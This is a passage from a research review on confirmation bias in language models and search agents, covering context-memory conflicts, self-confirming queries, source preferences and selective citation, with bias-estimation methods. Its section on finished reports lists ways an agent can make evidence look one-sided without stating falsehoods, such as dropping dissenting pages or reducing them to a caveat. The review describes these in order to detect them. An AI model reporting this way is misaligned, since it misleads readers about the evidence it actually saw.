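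Completeness also affected the preference. Search systems often cut articles into pieces of fixed length, which can remove context that a passage needs. Tan and colleagues had models write longer passages, then cut these at the end of a sentence to make them as incomplete as the Wikipedia passages, while keeping length and similarity to the question about the same. On search questions, this reduced how often Llama2-13B favored the generated passage from 80% to 63%, and how often GPT-3.5 did from 88% to 74%.

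Relevance is a weaker explanation for the results of Xie and colleagues, because both passages in each pair were complete and written to support an answer. The two could still differ in relevance. In the example about *The Cardinal*, the agreeing passage opens with who produced the film, while the dissenting one opens with Otto Preminger's career. But GPT-4, which had the strongest preference for memory on PopQA, was the exception in the work of Wan and colleagues.

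Matching the pages on a similarity score would help, but such scores may also depend on a model's memory. Many search systems use language models to judge relevance, and *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) tests whether these systems favour a passage that contains the expected answer even when it describes the wrong relationship. A system with this bias might rate a passage that names Paris as relevant to a question about France's capital, even if the passage discusses something else.

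A better control would use two models with opposite closed-book answers. Suppose one answers 1931 and the other 1932, and both read the same two pages, one supporting each date. If the 1931 page is clearer or more relevant, both models should give it more weight. If each model gives more weight to the page that agrees with its memory, the difference can't come from the pages alone.

### Real documents and wrong memories

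Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used real documents with correct answers instead of invented pages or false alternatives. They first asked models six sets of questions without any documents and kept only the wrong answers that a real document contradicted. For example, a model answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, while the document correctly gave the disease as cholera. The model then read the document and answered again.

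The models rarely repeated their mistakes. Depending on the question set, Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer on 0.4% to 3.4% of questions, Mistral-7B on 0.1% to 3.3%, and Mixtral-8x7B on 0.1% to 6.2%. On average, Llama2-7B and Mixtral gave the correct answer 77% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were new mistakes.

Kortukov and colleagues gave models real, accurate documents, which the models had no good reason to reject. They conclude that models ignoring contradictory documents is not a significant practical problem. This conclusion is the most serious challenge to the idea that confirmation bias stops retrieval from correcting a model.

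Their setting was easier than a normal search, however, because each model read one relevant document that always contained the correct answer. Xie and colleagues got similar results in a comparable test, where all the evidence contradicted the model's memory. The single-document setting does not show what a model would do if another page repeated the model's mistake.

Kortukov and colleagues found a hint of this when they examined cases where the model kept a wrong remembered answer. In one example, the model was asked who the main performer was at the Super Bowl halftime show. According to the document, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests, but the model kept its closed-book answer, Beyoncé. Across the question sets, Llama2-7B's wrong remembered answer appeared in the document in 32% to 88% of the cases where the model kept it, but in only 5% to 28% of all cases.

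Llama2-7B was 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to keep its wrong answer when that answer appeared in the document. The increase was 1 to 10 points for Mistral and 2 to 10 points for Mixtral. Kortukov and colleagues call this *parametric bias*. But it could also occur because a document that mentions several performers is harder to read correctly than one that mentions only Coldplay, so they ran two further tests.

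In the first, they masked the remembered answer wherever it appeared in the document. On real search questions, this halved the share of wrong answers that Llama2-7B kept, from 1.4% to 0.7%, but the model did not become more accurate because it mostly gave a different wrong answer. Some of the original failures were therefore probably reading errors. Newer models make such errors too. The models that Naphade tested detected at least 89.8% of conflicts between documents, but the weakest matched documents to the correct side only about 76% of the time.

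In the second test, the researchers added the remembered answer after the document, labeled "Unrelated text". For a question about which other radio station would broadcast a game, for example, they added "talkSPORT". This text gave no evidence for the answer, but the models kept more of their mistakes when it was there.

| Questions | Llama2-7B, original document | Llama2-7B, remembered answer added | Mixtral-8x7B, original document | Mixtral-8x7B, remembered answer added |
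|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 8.4% |
| SQuAD | 0.4% | 12.0% | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.8% | 7.6% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| TriviaQA | 3.4% | 11.0% | 6.2% | 16.1% |
| SearchQA | 2.2% | 6.6% | 3.4% | 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | 1.3% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.3% |

Even a well-founded prior does not justify this, because a bare name labelled as unrelated should not change the odds that an answer is correct. However, the table compares the altered prompt only with the original one, so perhaps the model would sometimes have chosen any prominent name of the right type. To show that memory is responsible, an experimenter would also have to add a wrong answer that the model had not given, and check that the model chose it less often than one it had given.

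If the effect passes that test, it is a narrower form of confirmation bias, in which the model picks a familiar answer out of the text whether or not the text supports it. The model is not favoring a page that agrees with its belief, since the only page supports the correct answer. Kortukov and colleagues suggest that this could explain the preference Xie and colleagues found, because a page that supports the remembered answer also has to mention it. Xie and colleagues' test with shortened pages fits this, since ChatGPT was just as likely to keep its answer when the agreeing page contained only that answer.

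*Anchored Confabulation* (2026) describes a similar effect on questions that require three linked facts. When a model received the first fact and some retrieved passages, its score for confident fabrication rose from 0.613 to 0.656. Without the passages, the first fact did not raise the score. The proposed explanation is that the passages seemed to match a chain of facts that the model had filled in from memory. The increase is small, but it suggests that text can strengthen a remembered answer without supporting it.

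An experimenter could test this explanation by comparing two pages about the bridge. One would give 1931 as the year it opened, and the other would give 1931 only as the year its builders signed a contract, with no opening date. If both pages made a model equally likely to keep 1931, the model would be responding to the familiar year and not to the evidence. This would matter most for research agents, because the more pages they read, the more likely it is that at least one page contains the remembered answer.

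### How the two answers compete inside a model

A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If each year is a single token, the odds between them depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(1931) / P(1932) = exp(z₁₉₃₁ − z₁₉₃₂)

A model would show confirmation bias if a page that agreed with its memory changed these scores more than an equally good page that disagreed. Competition between memory and the pages is not in itself a bias, because both can change the scores.

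Researchers have traced parts of this competition to attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) studied prompts in which a statement contradicted a fact the model had stored. The most influential heads all attended to the false answer in the statement. Several raised that answer's score. Two others shifted the output toward the stored fact, mainly by lowering the false answer's score rather than raising the true one's.

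These two heads are the closest thing in this research to a mechanism for discounting a page that contradicts the model's memory. But a head that lowered the score of any word it attended to in the prompt would have the same effect without comparing the word with memory. An experimenter could test this by changing the statement to match the stored fact. If the heads lowered the matching word's score just as much, they would not be responding to the contradiction.

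*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a similar competition in models that read images. A small set of attention heads in the upper layers resolved conflicts between the image and stored knowledge. Attention generally favoured the image, while the feed-forward layers favoured what the model had learned in training. There is also evidence that such components influence the answer. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers shifted models towards either the text or memory by altering internal features or removing attention heads.

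Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Memory vs. Context?*, testing 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral families. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital. They converted the model's internal state after each layer into word probabilities and compared the scores for London and Warsaw. In every family, a clear gap between the two appeared only in the second half of the network.

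Fouilhé and colleagues also found that larger models generally relied more on memory, but that small changes to the prompt could matter more than size. Rewording the question alone changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the remembered answer by up to 95 percentage points. Inserting about 100 words of unrelated text about plant cells between a false statement and the question made Pythia-2.8B follow the statement 93% of the time instead of 29%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same kind of text had the opposite effect.

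A model's preference for memory is therefore not fixed, so one prompt cannot measure it. Individual heads may not have fixed roles either. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, the 2025 work that introduced their question set found that heads favouring memory and heads favouring the text can switch roles when the conflict changes slightly.

All these experiments on internal mechanisms gave the model one contradictory statement or image, not several pages. They show how a stored answer competes with an answer in the prompt, but not whether agreeing with memory changes how much weight a page gets. An experimenter could test this by giving a model one page for each year and blocking its attention to one page at a time. If blocking the 1931 page, which agrees with memory, changed the difference in scores more than blocking the 1932 page did, the 1931 page would have had more influence. The experimenter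 could then swap the years on the two pages. If the page that now said 1931 had more influence, the cause would be the year, not the rest of the page.

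## How a model's belief affects what it searches for and opens

In most of the experiments described so far, someone else chose the pages the model read. When a research agent chooses its own, its queries may not return pages that contradict its belief, or it may see such pages in the results and not open them.

### Two queries about the bridge

Suppose ten independent pages give the bridge's opening year, four as 1931 and six as 1932. These pages are the *candidate pool*, the fixed set of documents an agent could have read on the question. A simple search tool ranks pages by how many of the query's words they contain and returns the top three.

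If the agent searches for "bridge opening year", all ten pages match equally well and the tool returns three at random. The chance that all three give 1931 is 1 in 30. If the agent searches for "bridge opening year 1931", the four pages that give 1931 match one more word than the rest, so all three results come from those four. Commercial search engines use many other signals, which should reduce the difference, but including the expected answer in a query still tends to favour pages that mention it.

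The agent could then weigh each page correctly and still become overconfident. If each source is right 75% of the time, three randomly chosen pages giving 1931 should multiply the odds by 27, raising prior odds of 4 to 1 to 108 to 1, a probability of 99%. But the second query returns three such pages whenever the pool contains at least three. A pool of ten pages almost certainly contains that many if the bridge opened in 1931, and has a 47% chance of containing them if it opened in 1932. The three results should therefore multiply the odds by only about 2.1, for a probability of 89%. Testing only how the agent weighs each page would miss this error.

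### Testing a belief and avoiding contrary evidence

The second query uses what Klayman and Ha called a *positive test strategy*, in which people test a hypothesis by examining cases where they expect it to hold. Wason's students did this when they tried 8, 10, 12, and the models that Jhaveri and colleagues tested mostly did the same.

A positive test can prove a belief wrong. If no page in the pool gave 1931, the second query would return three pages giving 1932. An agent that knew how the tool ranked pages could infer that all ten contradicted its belief, which should divide its odds on 1931 by about 59,000. Positive testing works less well when the pool contains pages supporting each year, because the query finds enough support for the agent to stop searching.

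Avoidance differs from positive testing because the agent must first have some sign of the contrary evidence. It might see a search result containing "opened in 1932" and not open the page, or read a reference to the 1932 opening ceremony and not follow it up. An agent using a positive test may have no such sign, and may include 1931 in the query simply because it is the only year the agent recalls.

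A log of the agent's actions can help distinguish positive testing from avoidance of contrary evidence. A query that includes the expected answer before any contrary evidence has appeared is a positive test. Leaving a visibly contrary result unopened is better evidence of avoidance, although the agent may have stopped only because it already had what seemed like enough evidence.

### Queries that begin with the model's own guess

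*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines whether search agents discover answers on the web or mainly check answers they already have. Much of the evidence comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions with a fixed library of documents, labeled to show which ones support each answer. Without tools, six models, including Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the right answer in at least one of four attempts on 20% to 45% of the questions, so they often had a correct answer available before searching.

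The study traced the key information in each query to its first appearance, and classed the query as *model-originated* if that was in the model's own reasoning or *retrieval-originated* if it was in the search results. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

This shows that the models' own ideas guided much of the search, but it doesn't show that the models were trying to confirm a remembered answer. BrowseComp-Plus questions describe something through clues, so an agent often has to think of candidate answers and test them. An agent that thought of six and rejected five could still produce mostly model-originated queries. The classification doesn't record whether a query contained the model's closed-book answer.

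The agents also seemed to ignore much of the supporting evidence they found. The study counted evidence as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. By this measure, the four models with reported results used the evidence after only 25% to 32% of the searches that returned it.

Some of this apparent neglect may come from repeated retrieval, since an agent has little reason to discuss a document again when it reappears. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed six agents on the same benchmark. In 20% to 29% of search steps, the only supporting documents the agents found were ones they had already retrieved. They found new ones in 6% to 23% of steps.

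*LiveBrowseComp* also tested models on searches that could not confirm the right answer. The study removed every supporting document from the library and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. With search, the models answered an average of 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% without tools. MiniMax M2.5, the best of the six without tools, fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6 fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

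The study interprets this as a sign that agents use search to confirm their own hypotheses. The result is also evidence against the models sticking to their remembered answers. If they had, they should have kept the correct ones even when they found no support, but they mostly gave them up or never committed to them. The instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to note uncertainty and avoid unsupported speculation.

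Liu and colleagues also found that agents rarely answered correctly without supporting evidence. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a document sufficient to derive the answer and others did not. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. All the agents used the same search tool, so differences in what they found must have come from their queries. A model's knowledge could have helped it write better queries, but Liu and colleagues note that their analysis cannot separate such knowledge from skill at searching.

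Agents rely more on memory for easier questions. When *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) gave agents only false pages, GPT-5-mini still correctly answered 60% of the questions from an older, easier set, apparently from memory.

To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts from the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without searching, every model answered fewer than 2% of them correctly. With search, the eleven models scored 28% to 43%, 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, the set BrowseComp-Plus comes from. People using web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

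The lower scores suggest that knowledge from training helps agents considerably on the older questions. An agent that already suspects the right answer can confirm it in one or two searches. The study found many such short searches on BrowseComp but few on the new questions. This positive test strategy works well when the suspected answer is right, but it would cause errors when the answer is wrong and some pages support it. The benchmark doesn't isolate those cases.

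### A wrong answer planted before the search

For *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) built 1,000 small synthetic worlds, each with a question and 19 to 29 short documents about invented people and events. They tested ten models in three kinds of experiment and recorded what each agent searched for, found, opened and answered. The confirmation bias experiment used 200 of the worlds. Its results cover nine models, because Claude Fable 5 returned too many empty responses for a fair comparison.

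One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. Three documents, based on firsthand records from the time, supported the correct author, Dagny Vantiel, and three later records supported Maren Corvane. In one version, the agent received only the question. In another, the user also said they believed the answer was Maren Corvane but were not sure, and asked the agent to check. The agent could make up to eight tool calls, each to run a search or open a document.

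In the table, counter-evidence means a document that supports the correct answer rather than the planted one. The first three columns of results give the effect of the wrong hint in percentage points, with negative figures showing a small change in the opposite direction. The last two columns compare trials without and with the hint.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Fall in finding counter-evidence | Fall in opening it | Queries with the planted name | Wrong answers after opening counter-evidence |
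|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 14% → 79% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 15% → 68% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 0% → 15% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 12% → 8% | 23% → 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1% → 16% | 1% → 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0% → 2% | 5% → 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% → 6% | 0% → 0% |
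| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 10% → 14% | 1% → 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 16% → 29% | 0% → 0% |

The two GPT-5.6 models lost the most accuracy, mainly because their searches found counter-evidence less often. Each found it in about 76% of trials without the hint, but with the hint Luna found it in 21% and Sol in 35%. When they did open counter-evidence, the hint did not make them more likely to give the planted answer.

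The models' queries closely resemble the second query about the bridge. Both models usually included the planted name, and the search tool ranked documents by matching words, so the results mostly supported the planted author. This does not show that the models preferred to confirm the hint, because the user had asked them to check a name, and searching for it was an obvious way to start. Xiao and Yu acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate a preference for confirming evidence from repetition of the user's words.

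Qwen3-Next comes closest to avoiding counter-evidence. With the hint, it still found counter-evidence in 66% of trials, but opened it in only 39% of those trials, compared with 77% without the hint. However, the search previews could already reveal which author a document supported. Qwen3-Next might have ignored the contrary documents, judged them from their previews, or opened a supporting document first and stopped there.

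Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss of accuracy. Opus included the planted name in 29% of its queries but found counter-evidence as often as before, so an agent that searches for the name can still find counter-evidence if it also runs broader searches.

### Errors after opening the contrary evidence

The hint hardly affected whether Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax found counter-evidence, but all three became less accurate. Haiku and GLM-5 also opened counter-evidence almost as often with the hint as without it. In trials where GLM-5 opened counter-evidence, it gave the planted answer 1% of the time without the hint and 25% of the time with the hint, so its errors must have arisen largely after it had found the evidence.

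One possible reason is that opening a single contrary document did not settle the question. Some documents supported each author, and the model had to recognise that records from the time were better evidence than later ones. Even without a hint, MiniMax gave the rival answer in 23% of the trials in which it had opened a document supporting the right one. If a model is unsure how to choose between conflicting records, a user's suggestion can determine its answer.

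The model may also have treated the user's belief as evidence. Shapira and colleagues found that models give too much weight to users' unsupported claims. Alternatively, the hint may have led the model to discount the document that contradicted it, which would be confirmation bias in weighing evidence. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same wrong answer. The scoring may also exaggerate the problem slightly, because it counts any incorrect response that contains the planted name as adopting the planted answer.

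### Why a planted hint is only a stand-in for memory

The agents had not learned these wrong answers in training, because Xiao and Yu invented the facts and a user supplied the hypothesis. The experiment therefore shows how a wrong answer in the prompt affects an agent's search, but does not test the effect of an answer from memory. A remembered answer might have more influence because the model is more confident in it, or less because no user has asked the model to check it.

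Two other versions of the prompt suggest that the user's involvement matters. A correct hint raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points, with the largest gain for Luna, which had also lost the most from a wrong hint. When Xiao and Yu instead asked the agents to state their own initial hypothesis before searching, accuracy changed by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and the only clear change was an improvement for GLM-5. But the questions were about invented people, so the models could only guess, and a guess is a poor substitute for an answer learned in training. The hypotheses in the two versions also differed in content and in how often they were right, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who proposed them.

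A direct test would use real questions and two models that give opposite answers from memory, and have both search the same pool of pages without a hint. If each model found more pages supporting its own remembered answer, and included that answer in its queries more often, belief would be a likely cause of the difference.

### Two instructions

Xiao and Yu then tried to reduce the effect of the wrong hint by adding one of two instructions to the system prompt. The first told the agent to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. The second told it to open at least one source supporting each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the changes from the wrong hint alone, in percentage points.

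| Model | Search for contrary evidence: opened | Search for contrary evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

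Telling agents to look for contrary evidence restored nearly all of Sol's lost accuracy and about two-thirds of Luna's. Telling them to read both sides helped less, perhaps because that instruction applied only to the candidates they had already seen. An agent whose search returned nothing about Dagny Vantiel could follow it without looking for her.

The results for GLM-5 and MiniMax show that opening more contrary pages is neither necessary nor sufficient for better answers. GLM-5 already opened counter-evidence in most trials, and the instruction seems to have improved its use of what it read. MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often but became less accurate. These tests covered only six models, and Xiao and Yu describe them as exploratory, so they do not establish which instruction suits which kind of failure.

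### Early directions that reinforce themselves

An agent's first queries can continue to affect its search long after it has read the results. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) describes the state of a search at step t as

sₜ = (x, mₜ)

where x is the original question and mₜ is the context available at that step. At the start, mₜ is empty. As the agent searches, the context fills with the results, and the agent uses them to write its next query. If the first query contains 1931, the results may mention the engineer who worked on the bridge that year, and the next query may include the engineer's name. The new query no longer contains the year but may still lead to pages from the same side.

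Xiao and Yu tested a related effect by giving agents a record of ten unsuccessful search steps and asking them to continue. One question was about an organisation founded by the curator of an event, but the searches in the record had focused on the event's organising committee instead. They checked whether any later search returned mostly documents from a productive route.

With no record of earlier work, all the agents tested found a productive route. Qwen3-Next did so in 87% of cases after a neutral record of the same length, but in only 23.5% after the dead-end record. For seven other models, the dead-end record lowered the rate by 4 to 17 points compared with the neutral record, while MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference. The agents therefore seem to have been influenced by what was in the context, with no sign that it mattered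 whether the past decisions were their own.

Committing to an idea early can also save a lot of work. Liu and colleagues compared the agents GLM 5.1, which tended to settle on a candidate and verify it, and Kimi K2.6, which tried more new directions. On one question, GLM found the author of an article in 19 rounds of searching, while Kimi used 90 rounds without finding the answer.

On another question, the clues pointed to Idaho and its state bird, the mountain bluebird. GLM misread a clue about a border with a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, made the remaining clues fit and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi checked a series of American states and found Idaho. Neither style was always better. Of the two, only GLM was right on 109 of the 830 questions, and only Kimi on 68. A wrong remembered answer could misdirect a search in the same way as GLM's misread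 clue.

*Explore Before Committing* proposes HypoSearch, a method that tries to keep an agent searching in more than one direction. At each step, the agent decides whether the question is clear enough for it to follow one path. If not, it writes several hypotheses, which can be answers, explanations or kinds of evidence to look for. It then runs a search for each in parallel and compares what it finds. For the bridge, one search might start from 1931, another from 1932 and a third from newspaper reports of the opening ceremony.

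This design prevents one early query from determining the rest of the search, but the same model writes all the hypotheses. If it hasn't generated 1932 as a candidate, it may propose three ways of confirming 1931. It may also propose only one hypothesis when it is confident in a wrong answer. The hypothesis about newspaper reports helps here because it could lead to the right year even if the model hasn't proposed that year itself.

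### Preferences for particular websites

An agent can also be selective because it prefers certain websites, whatever answer they give. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied this in 12 models, using 4,822 requests to find products, accommodation and scholarly papers. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and varied the order of the results so that each item appeared once in every position.

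Every model preferred some websites and avoided others in all three areas. For example, most models preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. These preferences could outweigh the quality of the item. Song and colleagues examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent selected exactly one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. They chose it 19% of the time when both websites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the better item came from the preferred website and the worse one from the avoided website.

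The models' preferences came partly from the name of the website. When Song and colleagues swapped the web addresses of two otherwise unchanged papers, the models selected a paper 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it had the preferred address. The effect was generally larger for products. Hiding the addresses and names weakened the preferences but did not remove them, so the items must also have differed in ways the requirements did not capture.

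A model may prefer a website because of a belief it learned in training. Song and colleagues trained three small models to choose the better of two products labelled with invented shop names. When the models later chose between equally good products, they picked a shop 70% to 75% of the time if its name had appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, and 25% to 29% of the time if it had done so in only 20%.

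A model's belief about a shop can be useful when information is missing. If a product page gives no price, it may be reasonable to expect a shop known for low prices to be cheaper. When the same suitable price was added to both products, all five models tested chose the preferred shop's product less often, by 3 to 28 points. Most still chose it much more than half the time, even though price no longer gave them a reason to.

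The study concerned choices between products, hotels and papers, not between pages that make conflicting claims. But a preference for certain websites could look like confirmation bias if the page that agrees with a model's memory is on a website it prefers. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could show an agent two search results about the bridge, from different websites and giving different years, and then swap the years. Always opening the result from the same website would indicate a source preference, while always opening the result that gives 1931 would indicate that the agent selects pages that agree with its memory.

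## Which sources a finished report foregrounds and which it drops

An agent that has opened pages on both sides of a question can fit only part of what it read into its report, even a long one, so some omission is normal. Omission becomes a problem when the agent mostly leaves out pages that contradict its conclusion, because the reader then sees a more one-sided set of evidence than the agent did.

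### Four ways to shrink a dissenting page

Suppose the bridge agent reads several pages that give 1932 as the bridge's opening year but concludes that it opened in 1931. The agent can play down those pages in four ways without writing anything false.

- It can leave a page out altogether.
- It can cite a page only for a side fact, such as the length of the main span. The page then appears among the sources as if it supported the report.
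- It can reduce the pages to a caveat, such as a closing remark that some sources give a slightly different date.
- It can mention the majority view without its count, writing that sources differ between 1931 and 1932 when eight give 1931 and twelve give 1932.

Checkers usually test citations by asking whether the cited page supports each sentence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) that this cannot show whether the agent's search gave a representative view of the available documents. It also misses all four kinds of omission. An uncited page leaves no sentence to check, and in the other three cases the sentence is true: the length of the span is correct, some sources do give a different date, or sources do differ. To find the omissions, a checker has to start from the pages the agent could have used and look for each one in the report.

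Even when a strong prior can justify the agent's conclusion, the report should show the disagreement, because the reader cannot see what the model learned in training and needs the dissenting pages to judge whether 1931 is right. The agent may still have good reasons to leave out a page, for example if the page copies another. Because pages can copy one another, a bare count of them can mislead a reader, just as paraphrases swayed the models in Naphade's GroupQA experiments.

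### From twenty pages to five citations

In the following invented example, 20 pages in the candidate pool date the bridge, and the agent's closed-book answer is 1931. The last column gives the probability a reader would assign to 1931 if they started at 50%, saw only the pages in that row, and counted each as an independent source that is right 75% of the time.

| Stage | Pages giving 1931 | Pages giving 1932 | Share giving 1931 | Probability of 1931 |
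|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the pool | 8 | 12 | 40% | 1% |
| Found by the search | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Opened | 4 | 3 | 57% | 75% |
| Cited | 4 | 1 | 80% | 96% |

Every citation in this report is accurate, but a reader who trusts the cited pages will be almost sure of the year, even though most pages in the pool contradict it.

The ratio of agreeing to dissenting pages started at 0.67. Searching multiplied it by 1.5, perhaps because some queries contained the remembered year. Opening pages multiplied it by 1.33, and citing them multiplied it by 3. Searching and opening combined only doubled the ratio, so the agent's choice of citations tilted the evidence more than both. A check of only the pages the agent opened would have missed this change.

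These numbers alone would not prove bias. If the agent had chosen five of its seven opened pages at random, it would have cited all four agreeing pages and one dissenting page 14% of the time. It might also have dropped two dissenting pages because they were copies of the third. To rule out chance and differences in quality, a study would have to find the same pattern across many reports when the agreeing and dissenting pages were equally good.

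### Estimating what the whole pool supports

Xiao and colleagues developed a way to estimate how far the documents an agent reads differ from the pool they come from. They give each document a score Y between −1 and 1, where the sign shows which side it supports and the size shows how strongly. The *candidate-pool target* is the average over all N documents:

θ* = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N

Their *Opened Mean* is the average over only the documents the agent read. If a page that gives 1931 scores +1 and one that gives 1932 scores −1, the bridge pool has a target of −0.20 and an Opened Mean of +0.14. The five cited pages would average +0.60, but the method does not examine which pages the agent cited.

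The target describes the chosen pool of documents, which may differ from the wider web and from the truth. By default it weights all documents equally, so twelve copies of the same document count twelve times, although Xiao and colleagues allow weights that correct for quality or duplication.

Their third measure, *ranking sensitivity*, is how much an estimate changes when the search tool lists supporting documents first instead of opposing ones. The pool is the same in both cases, so an estimate of what it supports should not change.

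Their method, *Causal Evidence Selection Correction*, estimates the target from a single search in five steps.

1. Before the search, a separate predictor estimates every document's score from features that are already visible. The average of these predictions, m̄, is the first estimate of the target.
2. When the agent opens a document, the method compares its actual score with the prediction.
3. It divides the difference by the number of documents in the pool and by the probability p that the agent would open that document. Documents that the agent was unlikely to open therefore count for more.
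4. It also divides by s, the probability that the search would last until that round, to allow for searches that stop early.
5. It adds up the results, divides by K, the maximum number of rounds, and adds this correction to m̄.

As a formula, with m for a document's predicted score and t for the round, this is:

raw estimate = m̄ + (1/K) × Σ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

The correction works even if the predictions are poor. Suppose the predictor gives every bridge page a score of 0 and the agent opens one page. Each of the eight agreeing pages has an 8% chance of being opened and each of the twelve dissenting pages has a 3% chance, so the agent opens an agreeing page 64% of the time. Over many searches, the Opened Mean would average +0.28. The raw estimate is 1 / (20 × 0.08) = +0.625 after an agreeing page and −1 / (20 × 0.03) = −1.67 after a dissenting one. These average 0.64 × 0.625 − 0.36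 × 1.67 = −0.20, which is the correct target.

Any single estimate can still be far off, and −1.67 is not a possible score. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply only part of the correction, about half in their main tests, and limit the result to between −1 and 1. This *shrinkage* makes the estimate more stable but no longer exactly right on average.

The method requires a record of the selection probabilities, and every document must have some chance of selection. If some documents have none, the method can give only a range, so a precise correction is unavailable when a search is most one-sided. In the earlier example, where the query contained 1931, the search tool could not return a dissenting page, so there would have been none to use in the correction. In a simulation where the agent could reach an average of only 3.6% of the documents, the ranges always contained the true target, but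 ranges based on so few documents would cover about 96% of the scale.

### Results on medical reviews and a public agent

The main test used 200 questions from MS2, a collection of systematic reviews of medical studies, with 3,169 candidate studies. A study's score was the probability that it reported a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it reported a significant decrease. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, each ran a four-round search on every question under three orderings of the studies, for a total of 1,200 searches.

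The second test used Open Deep Research, a public research agent, with Qwen2.5-32B as its language model. Xiao and colleagues replaced its search tool with one that recorded the probability of selecting each document. The 36 tasks came from PERSPECTRUM, a set of debatable claims with documents for and against them. They ran each task three times in each of two orderings, for a total of 216 runs with four searches each. The main analysis used the first two documents selected in each run.

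In the table, error is the average distance from the candidate-pool target.

| Estimate | Medical reviews: error | Medical reviews: ranking sensitivity | Public agent: error | Public agent: ranking sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened Mean | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Prediction and correction, no shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
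| Full method | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

Compared with the Opened Mean, the full method reduced error by 9.2% on the medical reviews and 60.1% with the public agent. It reduced ranking sensitivity by 39.4% and 87.2%, respectively.

The correction for selective reading contributed little to the larger improvement. With the public agent, prediction alone achieved about 97% of the reduction in error. On the medical reviews, the correction without shrinkage was slightly worse than the Opened Mean. Xiao and colleagues also compared their method with simple shrinkage in 28 settings. At equal accuracy, their method was clearly less sensitive to order in 10 settings and clearly more sensitive in none. At equal sensitivity, its error was clearly larger in 10 settings and clearly smaller in 3.

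The uncorrected results better show how reports go wrong. Each pair of runs with the public agent had the same documents and first query, and differed only in which side the search tool favoured. That difference moved the Opened Mean by an average of 0.585 on a scale 2 points wide. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 64% of the pairs and the sequences of selected documents differed in 75%. In about half the runs, the Opened Mean and the pool fell into different categories (positive, neutral or negative), so a faithful summary of the opened documents would have misrepresented the pool.

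Longer searches reduced the problem but did not solve it. In a separate PERSPECTRUM test with up to ten rounds, the Opened Mean's error fell from 0.84 after the first round to 0.41 after the tenth, but its ranking sensitivity was still 0.96. The orderings were deliberately one-sided, so these figures show how strongly order can affect an agent but don't measure its effect in ordinary use.

### Why correcting the estimate does not measure the effect of the search

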